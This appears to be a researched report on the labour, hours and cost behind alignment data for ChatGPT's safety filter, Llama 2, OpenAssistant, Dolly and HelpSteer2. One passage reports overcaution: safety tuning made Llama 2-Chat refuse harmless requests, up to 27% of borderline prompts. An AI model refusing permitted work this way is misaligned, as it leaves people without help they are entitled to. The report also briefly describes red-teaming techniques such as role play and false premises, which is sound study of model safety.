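Invoices from OpenAI's vendors would settle how many hours the contractors worked, since they record the hours billed. Without them, the number of contractors who started each month would give the average headcount, and the weekly hours in a typical contract would remove most of the remaining uncertainty. It would also help to know how many people left early or did very little, because a few contractors can produce much of the data, as they did on WebGPT. By the rough estimate given earlier, Mercor's active contractors averaged about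 five and a half hours a week. At that rate, OpenAI's 1,000 contractors would have worked only about 72,000 hours, well below the main range. Mercor is a marketplace, though, and programmers whom an agency recruited for a regular job may have worked much longer weeks.

Only part of this time certainly went into the kind of data used to align a chat model. If everyone worked the same hours, the programmers worked 52,000 to 208,000 hours in total and the labellers 78,000 to 312,000. The estimate for alignment data therefore ranges from 52,000 hours, counting only the programmers and assuming that their paid work resembled the test, to 520,000 hours, counting everybody. Even the low estimate is three times the upper estimate for InstructGPT.

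The cost is even less certain, because no source gives the rates OpenAI paid for these people. At the hypothetical billed rate of $30 an hour used earlier for InstructGPT, 130,000 to 520,000 hours would have cost $3.9 million to $15.6 million. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid for labelling in Kenya, the only billed rate from this period that journalists have documented, they would have cost $1.6 million to $6.5 million. The programmers probably cost more than that. OpenAI could easily have afforded any of these amounts, since Microsoft had confirmed a multibillion-dollar investment in the company the week before Semafor's report.

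### Labelling text for a safety filter in Kenya

OpenAI began sending text to Sama in November 2021, eight months before the hiring that Semafor described. Sama, a San Francisco vendor, employed labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India and advertised itself as an "ethical AI" company. Perrigo (2023) investigated the work for TIME in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviews with four Sama employees who had worked on the project.

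GPT-3 had learned from text scraped from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks, so OpenAI wanted to build a filter for such material. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to read all the training data and remove the material by hand. OpenAI therefore paid labellers to read a sample of passages and mark those that described sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. It used the labelled passages to train a classifier, a separate model that estimates whether a new passage belongs to one of these categories.

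The classifier could then check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and remove harmful text from the data used to train later models. It extended the labellers' judgement to far more text than they could have read, much as a reward model does with comparisons.

OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that these labellers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which the company eventually built into ChatGPT. Later accounts often say the labellers trained ChatGPT itself, which is slightly misleading because they did not write answers for the chatbot to imitate or choose between its answers. Their labels are alignment data in the broad sense of ratings that helped make the product behave as OpenAI intended.

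The categories were sometimes hard to apply. In March 2022, a labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether to mark a story as sexual violence when it began with a clear sexual assault but later became ambiguous about the victim's consent. The document that records her question contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Researchers answered such questions from InstructGPT's labellers in a chat room, but a labeller at a vendor may have had to decide alone, and the classifier would have learned from her decision.

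### How many hours the contracts bought

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. At the billed rate of $12.50 an hour, that would pay for about 16,000 hours. But Sama ended the work early, and both companies told Perrigo that OpenAI had not paid the full amount. OpenAI put the value of the contracts at "about $150,000 over the course of the partnership", which would pay for about 12,000 hours. That is similar to the estimate for InstructGPT's training data, although here the money went on a single safety tool.

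The headcount offers a way to check this. Around three dozen people worked on the project in nine-hour shifts, split into three teams that each covered one subject. At five shifts a week, 36 people would work 1,620 hours a week and reach 12,000 hours in seven and a half weeks. But at least thirteen weeks passed between November, when OpenAI began sending text, and March, when Sama delivered its last batch. In that time, 36 people on that schedule would have worked about 21,000 hours, at a cost of more than $260,000.

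The teams may have started small, or their members may have spent part of the week on other projects. Sama may also have billed only for the junior labellers' hours. It told Perrigo that the $12.50 covered infrastructure and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders, so the invoices may not have listed the hours those staff worked. In that case, people worked more than 12,000 hours in total.

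Sama and its employees disagreed about how quickly the labellers had to work. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

| | Employees and documents | Sama's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Minutes per passage | 2.2 to 3.6 | 7.7 |
| Cost to OpenAI per passage | $0.45 to $0.75 | $1.61 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |

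The minutes and cost per passage are calculated from the shift length and the billed rate. To label 250 passages averaging 500 words in a nine-hour shift, a worker would have to read about 230 words a minute without a break. That is close to an ordinary reading speed and leaves no time to think about the label. The highest figure is therefore plausible only if the passages were short or the workers skimmed them.

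Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages. Labellers working at Sama's stated pace would get through about 93,000 in 12,000 hours, which is consistent with that report. At the pace employees described, they would get through 200,000 to 333,000. The employees could still be right if several people labelled each passage, or if much of the time went on training and checking. The three employees who gave the higher range were describing what managers expected, which may have been more than most people achieved.

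### What the labellers earned

Most of the labellers were agents, the most junior grade. According to three employees, an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or about $170. Agents also received about $70 a month because the material was explicit, and commission for meeting targets for speed and accuracy. Perrigo calculated that they took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could earn up to $2 an hour. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour.

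Sama told Quartz Africa, in a statement quoted by the African technology site Condia, that it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month, and that this was more than double the minimum wage and well above a living wage. An agent's salary and explicit-content bonus add up to roughly 30,000 shillings, so the two sides roughly agree on monthly pay. The upper limit of $3.74 an hour that Sama gave Perrigo is harder to reconcile with these figures. Over twenty nine-hour shifts, $323 a month is $1.79 an hour, less than half that limit. Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to it.

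In the same statement, Sama compared its pay to an American wage of $30 to $45 an hour. That wage is about 25 times the hourly equivalent of Sama's monthly figures, a larger gap than the difference in living costs between Kenya and the United States.

Sama's labellers took home between 11% and 16% of the hourly rate OpenAI paid for their work. Mercor's contractors, by comparison, receive about two-thirds of what its customers pay. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because Sama had to pay for an office, managers and benefits, while a marketplace contractor works at home and pays tax out of the fee. Even so, Sama's extra costs would have to be very high to account for most of the difference. The American contractors in NBC's report earned $15 an hour, more than the full hourly rate OpenAI paid Sama.

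### Psychological harm and who was responsible for it

The text that OpenAI sent to Sama included graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. One labeller told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading such a passage, and that by Friday each week he was disturbed by thinking about what he had read. All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred.

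The four workers were entitled to see counsellors, but they said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because managers wanted them to be more productive. Two said they had access only to group sessions, and one of the four said Sama had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said it was "incorrect" that employees had only group sessions, and that they could see licensed therapists alone or in groups at any time.

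Four people out of about three dozen are too few to show how common such harm was, and people who had suffered may have been more willing to talk. But former labellers later made similar claims under their own names, and OpenAI did not deny that the work was distressing.

OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It had understood that labellers could refuse any task without a penalty, that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material and that one-to-one counselling was available. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI was mistaken about at least the counselling. InstructGPT's researchers dealt with their labellers directly and would have heard such complaints themselves, but on this project OpenAI knew about the labellers' conditions mainly from what Sama told it.

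Producing the data also harmed workers, which neither the contract value nor the estimate of hours reflects. The only payment for this harm that Perrigo found was a $70 monthly bonus, or about 39 cents an hour for an agent working 180 hours a month.

### How the work ended

In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images and charged $787.50, about 56 cents each. According to a billing document, the sample included images in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added instructions referring to illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such material, blamed a miscommunication and said that it had not opened the images. It did not say what the project was for, and the images appear to have been unrelated to ChatGPT.

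Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI within weeks, eight months before the contracts were due to end, and gave the image request as the reason. Four employees said their managers instead blamed a TIME investigation published on 14 February. It covered Sama's content moderation for Facebook, where employees viewed images of executions and abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would be winding down the OpenAI work. The timing fits the employees' account, but both reasons could have played a part.

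The decision ended the labellers' exposure to the material and reduced their income. Most moved to other projects that did not pay the explicit-content bonus, and some lost their jobs. One employee recalled telling managers that, for the team, the work had been "a way to provide for our families". In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and all work on text, and focus on labelling images for computer vision.

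### The petition, the union and the courts

In May 2023, 150 workers in Nairobi who had moderated or labelled material for large technology companies voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Perrigo reported in a later profile that they included Richard Mathenge, who had worked on the OpenAI project.

In July, Mathenge and three former colleagues, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, petitioned Kenya's parliament. Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* reports their claims that Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that did not adequately describe the job, and that the work had left them with conditions including post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and insomnia. They also said they had received no psychological support at all, whereas Perrigo's interviewees had described sessions that were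 rare and unhelpful.

The petitioners asked parliament to investigate Sama and similar companies and to withdraw the licences of any that exploited young Kenyans. They also wanted the law to recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard, and employment law to protect people who work through outsourcing companies.

In a reply published in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, OpenAI recognised that this was "challenging work" and called the labellers' efforts immensely valuable. It said it set ethical and wellness standards for its data annotators, but did not respond to the specific claims about illness and missing support.

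Most of the legal action since then has concerned Facebook moderators rather than the OpenAI team, but it could affect both, because it concerns whether people who work for a vendor can hold the vendor's customer responsible. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company, but the Court of Appeal rejected this argument on 20 September 2024 (Business Day, *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech*, 2026). The ruling allowed the claims to proceed but did not find Meta liable.

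Less than two months later, the Kenyan government published an outsourcing bill that included rules on who is responsible for outsourced workers. Business groups wanted responsibility to stay largely with the outsourcing company, while technology workers wanted it to extend to companies that control the work or benefit from it, which for the safety filter would have meant OpenAI. President William Ruto said publicly that Sama had approached him about its legal troubles, and he promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Workers tried to stop the bill in court, but the High Court declined to intervene in June 2026. The National Assembly passed it on 19 August, and the president had not yet signed it in late September, according to Business Day.

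Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) describes a hearing in Nairobi on 19 October 2026 at which the former moderators accused Meta, Sama and other companies of forced labour, unfair dismissal and breaking up attempts to form a union.

Labellers have also set up their own organisation, the Data Labelers Association. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reported on its campaign against low pay in March 2026. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told Arends (2026) for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that people working directly for Meta would be paid well and protected from harm, unlike those who work for it through a vendor.

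Sama's remaining business in Nairobi depended heavily on Meta, which ended a major contract there in April 2026. Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. One labeller told Arends that managers had blamed a Swedish newspaper's report about intimate footage recorded by Meta's camera glasses. If the managers were right, this was the second time in four years that Sama's labellers had lost work after journalists exposed what the work involved.

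In November 2026, three weeks after the hearing in Nairobi, TIME (2026) reported that Sama was going into liquidation. People with claims against the company may now find it harder to collect money from it, so it matters more to them whether Kenyan law also lets them claim against its customers.

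## Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that the public could download and adapt. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company turned the pretrained models into chat models, called Llama 2-Chat, and lists the number of comparisons it collected each week. An estimate of Meta's hours can therefore start from the number of comparisons, unlike the estimate for OpenAI's 1,000 contractors. In *Alignment-as-a-service*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who wrote the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the paper "the most public example of what people are paying for".

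Meta's labellers wrote 27,540 demonstrations and made 1,418,091 comparisons. That is about twice as many demonstrations as OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, and almost 28 times as many judgements, counting each of OpenAI's rankings as one judgement.

### Hiring through vendors

Meta found its labellers through several vendors, and its own staff organised the work and checked quality. The paper doesn't say how many labellers there were or what they earned, but it describes the four tests that candidates had to pass.

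- The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing.
- The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and answer writing. Candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of them.
- In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions, and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26.
- For the last, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, which the researchers scored by hand.

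The third test required 87% agreement, while OpenAI looked for about 75%. Like OpenAI's screening, it could exclude careful people with different preferences.

Experienced content managers then read the labellers' work and approved it, corrected small faults, or rejected it with an explanation. Touvron and colleagues found this necessary even with professional vendors, because data from different vendors produced models of markedly different quality.

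### Why Meta stopped collecting demonstrations

Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public collections of instructions and answers. Many of these examples were poorly written or too alike, especially for conversation. The model improved noticeably when the researchers set millions of them aside and used a much smaller number from their vendors.

Meta's researchers then compared 180 of the human answers with answers from the fine-tuned model and were surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. The model learns little when people are paid to write answers it can already produce, so Meta shifted the effort to comparisons. The check was small and informal, but the researchers had other reasons too. Even good labellers write very differently from one another, and a model that imitates them learns from their worst answers as well as their best. It also can't easily write better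 than the best of them, whereas people can recognise a better answer than they could have written.

Meta switched entirely to comparisons even sooner for safety, after a few thousand demonstrations. By then, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average labeller's.

### Making a comparison

A labeller wrote a prompt, received two answers from different versions of the model, and chose one. The labeller then rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Conversations averaged about four turns.

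Meta used single pairs instead of rankings like OpenAI's to make its prompts as varied as possible. Each pair cost more in labour because annotators had to read new text for every comparison.

Labellers also had separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. Detailed directions for making a bomb might help someone who asked for them, but they would break the safety rules. For helpfulness, labellers judged how well an answer met the request. For safety, they tried to provoke a harmful answer by combining a subject, such as theft or medical advice, with a technique, such as a false premise or role play. They then picked the safer response.

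For each safety comparison, labellers also recorded whether the answers were safe. Both were safe in 47% of cases and both unsafe in 35%. In the remaining 18%, only the preferred answer was safe. Meta discarded the cases where a labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

Meta trained one reward model on the helpfulness judgements and another on the safety judgements. During reinforcement learning, it used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and otherwise it used the helpfulness score. The researchers decided how much helpfulness to give up for safety when they set this threshold, so the labellers did not have to.

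The four-level scale changed the training too. Meta added a margin, m, to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) − m).

The margin was zero when the answers were almost equal and largest when one was significantly better. If the preferred answer scores one point more than the other, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart. In Meta's tests, the margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to as much as 80.7%. Overall accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point, but the margin required just one extra click from the labeller.

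### Why the comparisons came in weekly batches

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. If an early chat model often ignores the question, labellers' choices teach the reward model to favour answers that stay on the subject. Once the chat model has learned to do that, two answers to a new prompt may differ only in accuracy or tone. The reward model was trained on few comparisons of that kind, so it may score the answers badly.

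Meta collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of tuning. It added these to the existing training data to update the reward model. In a technique called rejection sampling, the chat model then wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta trained the chat model on that answer as if a person had written it. Meta trained five successive versions this way, adding PPO for the last. Labellers sometimes compared a new version's answers with the previous version's, which also tested whether the model had improved.

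The following table shows how quickly the work grew. The last column assumes 5 to 10 minutes per comparison and a 40-hour week.

| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per example | Full-time labellers needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 | 12 to 23 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 604 | 103 to 206 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 | 285 to 570 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 | 520 to 1,040 |

Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to more labellers joining and to labellers getting faster with practice. The last four batches contain more than half of the comparisons. More people probably took part than the table suggests, because contractors often work part time.

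The work also became harder. Meta asked for simple prompts at first and more complex ones later, and the conversations grew longer, so each comparison took more reading. As the model improved, labellers increasingly found the two answers almost equal.

Vendors are organised for this kind of repetition. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. The first batches help the laboratory correct its instructions, and it may throw much of that data away. The laboratory hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If its training software isn't ready, it has to keep buying comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust, and the comparisons soon go out of date. Demonstrations don't go out of date in this way, because people write them without using the current model's answers.

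### What more comparisons achieved

Meta kept 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. The final helpfulness model predicted the labellers' choice in 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons, and the safety model did so in 64.5% of safety comparisons. GPT-4, which was not trained on Meta's labels, scored about 58% on both, and guessing would score 50%.

These averages look poor partly because so many pairs were close. When labellers thought one answer significantly better, the helpfulness model was right 80.7% of the time and the safety model 94.3%. When they saw almost no difference, both were right about 55% of the time. Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear cases matter most for improving a chat model. This seems right, since choosing wrongly between two nearly equal answers does little harm.

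The reward models became more accurate as the weekly data accumulated, and larger models did better than smaller ones with the same data. Accuracy was still rising when Meta stopped, so more labelling would probably have helped. But the total had already grown 255-fold since the first batch, or about eight doublings. In OpenAI's summarisation project, each doubling added only about 1.1% to accuracy. If Meta's gains were similar, which is only a guess, another 1.1% would have required another 1.4 million comparisons.

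Adding labellers' safety comparisons made the chat model's answers to risky prompts safer without lowering its average helpfulness score, but it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that contained alarming words. Such refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 prompts that the researchers had designed to look dangerous. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* puts the refusal rate on such borderline prompts at up to 27%, and mentions users who were refused when they asked how to make spicy mayonnaise.

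### An estimate of the hours and cost

The paper doesn't report how long each comparison took, so the table below assumes either 5 or 10 minutes. It uses two billed hourly rates from the earlier estimates, the $12.50 that OpenAI paid Sama and the hypothetical $30.

| | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours on 1,418,091 comparisons | 118,000 | 236,000 |
| Cost at $12.50 an hour | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |
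| Cost at $30 an hour | $3.5 million | $7.1 million |
| Hours with allowance of 1.4 | 165,000 | 331,000 |
| Cost with allowance, at $12.50 | $2.1 million | $4.1 million |
| Cost with allowance, at $30 | $5.0 million | $9.9 million |

Five minutes per comparison may be too long. An average answer had 234 tokens, so two answers contain roughly 350 words, which take about a minute and a half to read. The labeller also had to write a prompt of one or two sentences and make a choice. A practised labeller might do this in three minutes, which would make the total about 71,000 hours before any allowance. This estimate assumes that labellers made a comparison at every turn of a conversation and had already read the earlier turns. The lengths in the paper fit that assumption, because the average example is about as long as three turns, whereas the average conversation had almost four. If labellers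 compared only the final answers, each comparison would include the time spent on the whole conversation, and 10 minutes would be more realistic.

Other work adds fewer hours than the uncertainty in this estimate. At 15 minutes each, the demonstrations took about 6,900 hours. For the final helpfulness tests, three labellers judged each pair of answers. That makes at least 56,000 judgements, or 4,600 to 9,300 hours at the same 5 to 10 minutes each. More than 350 people, including employees and contractors, also tried to get harmful answers from the model. Over several rounds, the number each person could obtain from the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 an hour. The paper doesn't give their total hours.

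Pretraining the Llama 2 models took 3,311,616 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of Meta's AI chips. That is 14 to 28 GPU-hours for every hour spent on comparisons, before the allowance, but an hour on a chip costs far less than an hour of a person's work. At a hypothetical $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining would have cost $6.6 million, while the comparisons would have cost $3.5 million to $7.1 million at $30 an hour. Buying comparisons for Llama 2 may therefore have cost about as much as the computing for pretraining, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had described the cost of collecting data for InstructGPT as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3.

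Within days of the release, Lambert separately estimated that the comparisons cost about $20 million, then corrected this in Interconnects to about $8 million because he had confused whole conversations with the turns inside them. He estimated $20 million to $45 million for the entire project. Eight million dollars is $5.64 per comparison, which would pay for about eight minutes of work at $30 an hour after dividing by an allowance of 1.4. It would also average more than $570,000 a week, more than the whole six-week contract in Lambert's book.

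*The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post, gives a much lower estimate of $0.30 to $0.67 per comparison, or $425,000 to $950,000 for all of Meta's comparisons. At $30 an hour, $0.67 pays for only 80 seconds of work, which is less than the time needed to read both answers. The estimate could be correct only if Meta paid well below that rate, and it excludes management and quality checks. A few million dollars is more plausible, and Lambert's $8 million is reasonable if the work was slow or the vendors charged a high rate.

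### How annotation changed with Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that for its next family of models, released a year later, Meta trained separate expert models for programming and for languages other than English, and used them to collect human annotations in those fields. The language expert was a copy of the main model, taken partway through pretraining and trained further on text that was 90% multilingual. It gave labellers better non-English answers to work on before the main model was ready.

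People supplied only part of the data for supervised fine-tuning. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual data, mostly open-ended prompts written by linguists and native speakers to resemble real use. Another 18.8% consisted of the model's best answers to prompts from people, so labellers influenced more of the data than the 2.4% they wrote. In mathematics, too, Meta asked people for questions that tested skills the model lacked, and the model wrote step-by-step solutions.

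For programming, Meta generated more than 2.7 million examples with its own models. The paper says that intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed the same faults, but that synthetic data was cheaper and did not depend on the labellers' expertise. Software ran many of the generated programs to check whether they worked. Without that check, training the largest model on its own output didn't help and could make it worse.

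Meta also relied mostly on its models for long documents, because reading them was too slow and tedious for people. Llama 3 could process 128,000 tokens at once, or about 96,000 words. At an ordinary reading speed, a labeller would need seven hours to read that much text before judging an answer.

Meta also changed how it trained on comparisons. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta used direct preference optimization (DPO) for Llama 3 and found that it needed less computing than PPO and worked better. DPO still requires comparisons, but it uses them to adjust the chat model directly, making preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, without a reward model scoring new answers during training.

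In a post reproduced in Personal Learnings' *Interconnects Library*, Lambert later estimated that Meta had spent $10 million to $20 million or more on comparisons for a newer model. He based this partly on the Llama 2 figures and partly on rumours, so it is weaker evidence than the weekly counts. He also wrote that comparisons were by then the only human data involved, but people also wrote prompts for Llama 3. In 2025, Meta took a large stake in Scale AI, which had supplied some of the labellers for InstructGPT.

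## Volunteers and employees as labellers in OpenAssistant and Dolly

Few organisations could spend millions of dollars on comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 2. In 2023, two groups tried to collect alignment data without hiring labellers. OpenAssistant, an open-source project to build an alternative to ChatGPT, asked volunteers to write and judge conversations on a public website. Databricks, which sells software for managing data, collected its data through a contest among its employees. Both groups released their data for anyone to use. The chip company Nvidia later gave away data it had paid vendors to collect, so outsiders can compare the volunteers' work with paid work.

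### How volunteers built a conversation

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of conversation trees. Each tree starts with one volunteer's prompt, such as a question about keeping basil alive indoors. Other volunteers play the assistant and write competing answers, and each answer can lead to a different follow-up question. Any path from the first prompt reads as an ordinary conversation. The answers serve as demonstrations, and volunteers rank competing answers to produce comparisons.

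The website divided this work into single steps, so a volunteer could do one task and leave without disrupting anyone else's work. The tasks were writing a prompt, answering as the assistant, replying as the user, rating a message and ranking answers. Answering as the assistant took the most effort because it often required research, but many volunteers said they enjoyed it most.

OpenAssistant's settings changed over time. One published version set a target of nine messages per tree, with three reviews of each message and three rankings of each set of competing answers. A tree of that size could have one prompt, two answers, a follow-up to each answer, and two answers to each follow-up. Volunteers would have to complete 45 tasks (nine messages to write, 27 reviews and nine rankings) to produce six demonstrations and three comparisons.

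The project used a voting method to combine the rankings. The method accepts the strongest preferences first and skips any that contradict those already accepted. If two volunteers rank three answers A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, then all three prefer A to C and B to C, and two of them prefer A to B. These preferences don't conflict, so the final order is A, B, C.

### Checking strangers' work

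OpenAssistant relied on its 13,500 volunteers to check each other's work, since it could not interview or fire them. Volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards, with more points for harder tasks. They received many of the points for an answer only if other volunteers later ranked it highly. A separate "Trollboard" listed the users with the most reports and negative ratings, which helped the small team of moderators decide whose work to inspect.

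Some OpenAssistant volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The project banned those it caught, deleted their contributions and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Köpf and colleagues acknowledge that some copied answers probably remain.

OpenAssistant Conversations also tested its moderation by running an automatic toxicity detector on about 75,000 messages. Deleted messages scored an average of 1.39% for sexually explicit content, compared with 0.18% for those that stayed. Both averages are low because moderators also deleted messages for factual errors or poor grammar, and deleting a message removed every reply below it, so a toxicity filter alone would have missed much of what they removed.

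### Who took part and how much they did

More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks for OpenAssistant. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. Machines wrote 8,576 of the messages and volunteers wrote the rest. In the release announcement, *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, Kilcher (2023) counts more than 600,000 "human-generated data points". The dataset reaches that number only if messages and ratings are both counted, so the figure is not comparable with a count of demonstrations.

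Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the project held a lottery to choose which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt, and just 10,968 were complete. A manager of paid labellers could have moved people from writing prompts to answering them.

The volunteers completed an average of 46 tasks each, but a small number of enthusiasts did a large share of the work. English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian account for over 83% of the messages, and the other thirty languages average fewer than 1,000 each. Spanish is well represented partly because prominent figures in the Spanish machine-learning community publicised the project.

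*OpenAssistant Conversations* reports a survey of 270 volunteers, about 2% of the total, who were reached through the project's chat server. Of the respondents, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. More than 95% were glad to have contributed, although about 41% found the tasks repetitive.

Nobody recorded the total hours. If an answer took 5 to 15 minutes, a prompt or follow-up one to three minutes, and a rating 30 seconds to two minutes, the work took about 11,000 to 37,000 hours, or 50 minutes to three hours per volunteer. This estimate excludes rankings and moderation. At the hypothetical billed rate of $30 an hour, the work would have cost about $340,000 to $1.1 million.

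### Results against ChatGPT

Köpf and colleagues used the data to fine-tune several pretrained models from other organisations, including Falcon and LLaMA. The table compares four of the fine-tuned models with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In the first test, language models judged the answers and gave each model a chess-style rating. The other two are a general set of tests from OpenAI and a programming test called HumanEval.

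| Model | Conversation rating | OpenAI's tests | Programming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked conversations only | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, with other datasets added | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 30B, SFT | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

One model beat ChatGPT in conversation but solved only 9% of the programming problems, compared with 72% for ChatGPT. Volunteers' demonstrations seem to have taught it to sound like a good assistant without giving it much of the ability. The pretrained models also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the quality of the volunteers' data alone.

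RLHF helped OpenAssistant's models less than it had helped InstructGPT. It raised LLaMA's conversation rating but lowered its programming score. Köpf and colleagues suspect that RLHF helped less because their volunteers had ranked answers written by people, whereas OpenAI's labellers had ranked a model's answers, which are the kind a reward model has to score during training. OpenAssistant planned to test this explanation by collecting rankings of its own models' answers.

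### Why OpenAssistant closed

Yannic Kilcher, one of the founders, announced in an October 2023 video that the project was ending, nine months after it began. Willison summarises his reasons in *OpenAssistant is Completed*: the founders considered the project a success because other teams were using the data, but they could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and moderation teams.

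The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the project had a staff of over 20 developers and specialists in data and security, plus a team for moderation and documentation. Several companies donated computing power. The labellers worked for free, but organising their work carried costs for as long as the site stayed open. LAION, the non-profit that hosted the project's pages, lists a final dataset called oasst2.

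### Databricks' contest

Databricks needed human data for a legal reason. It had trained the first version of its Dolly model for $30 on examples made with OpenAI's software, and customers immediately asked if they could use the model commercially. According to Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023), the answer was "probably not", because OpenAI's terms of service prohibited using its output to build competing models.

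Databricks hoped to match the roughly 13,000 demonstrations that OpenAI had used to train InstructGPT. It offered a prize to the 20 most productive labellers and published a leaderboard every night. Managers had doubted that they would get even 10,000 examples, but employees wrote more than 15,000 in a week. The examples covered seven kinds of task, including answering questions, summarising Wikipedia passages and creative writing, and employees could also write freely. Halfway through, they were also allowed to answer colleagues' questions if they could expect to answer correctly.

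*Free Dolly* credits the dataset to more than 5,000 employees, which works out to about three records each. The number who wrote records may be lower, because 5,000 was roughly the size of the whole workforce and the dataset's documentation refers only to "thousands" of contributors.

At 10 to 15 minutes per record, the contest took about 2,500 to 3,750 hours of employees' time. If each hour cost Databricks $100, which is a guess, the total was $250,000 to $375,000, plus the prizes. A vendor might have charged less, but hiring one would have taken longer than a week.

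Databricks kept the instructions short so that more people would finish the tasks, but warned that this may have made the work less rigorous. The data may contain typos and factual errors. Ali Ghodsi, the company's chief executive, said in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) that the contributors lived in 40 countries but were mostly male and included "very few doctors, very few musicians".

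The resulting model, Dolly 2.0, followed instructions much better than the pretrained model it was built on, but Databricks didn't consider it state of the art. It struggled with programming, mathematics, dates and producing lists of a requested length, and it had lost some of the original model's abilities, such as laying out a letter properly. With 12 billion parameters, it was small for the time. The contest produced demonstrations but no comparisons, so the data could not be used to train a reward model.

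### Nvidia's paid datasets

Nvidia paid for the kind of supervision that OpenAssistant and Dolly lacked. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,000 annotators in the United States were hired through Scale AI. The annotators rated two answers to each of 10,681 prompts for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly.

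Agreement between annotators was poor at first. Wang and colleagues measured it with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The score for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after Nvidia clarified its instructions and Scale AI checked each annotation at least twice. It reached 0.79 after Nvidia removed the answers that annotators still disagreed about. Part of the improvement therefore came from discarding disagreements, some of which Wang and colleagues recognise as real differences in taste.

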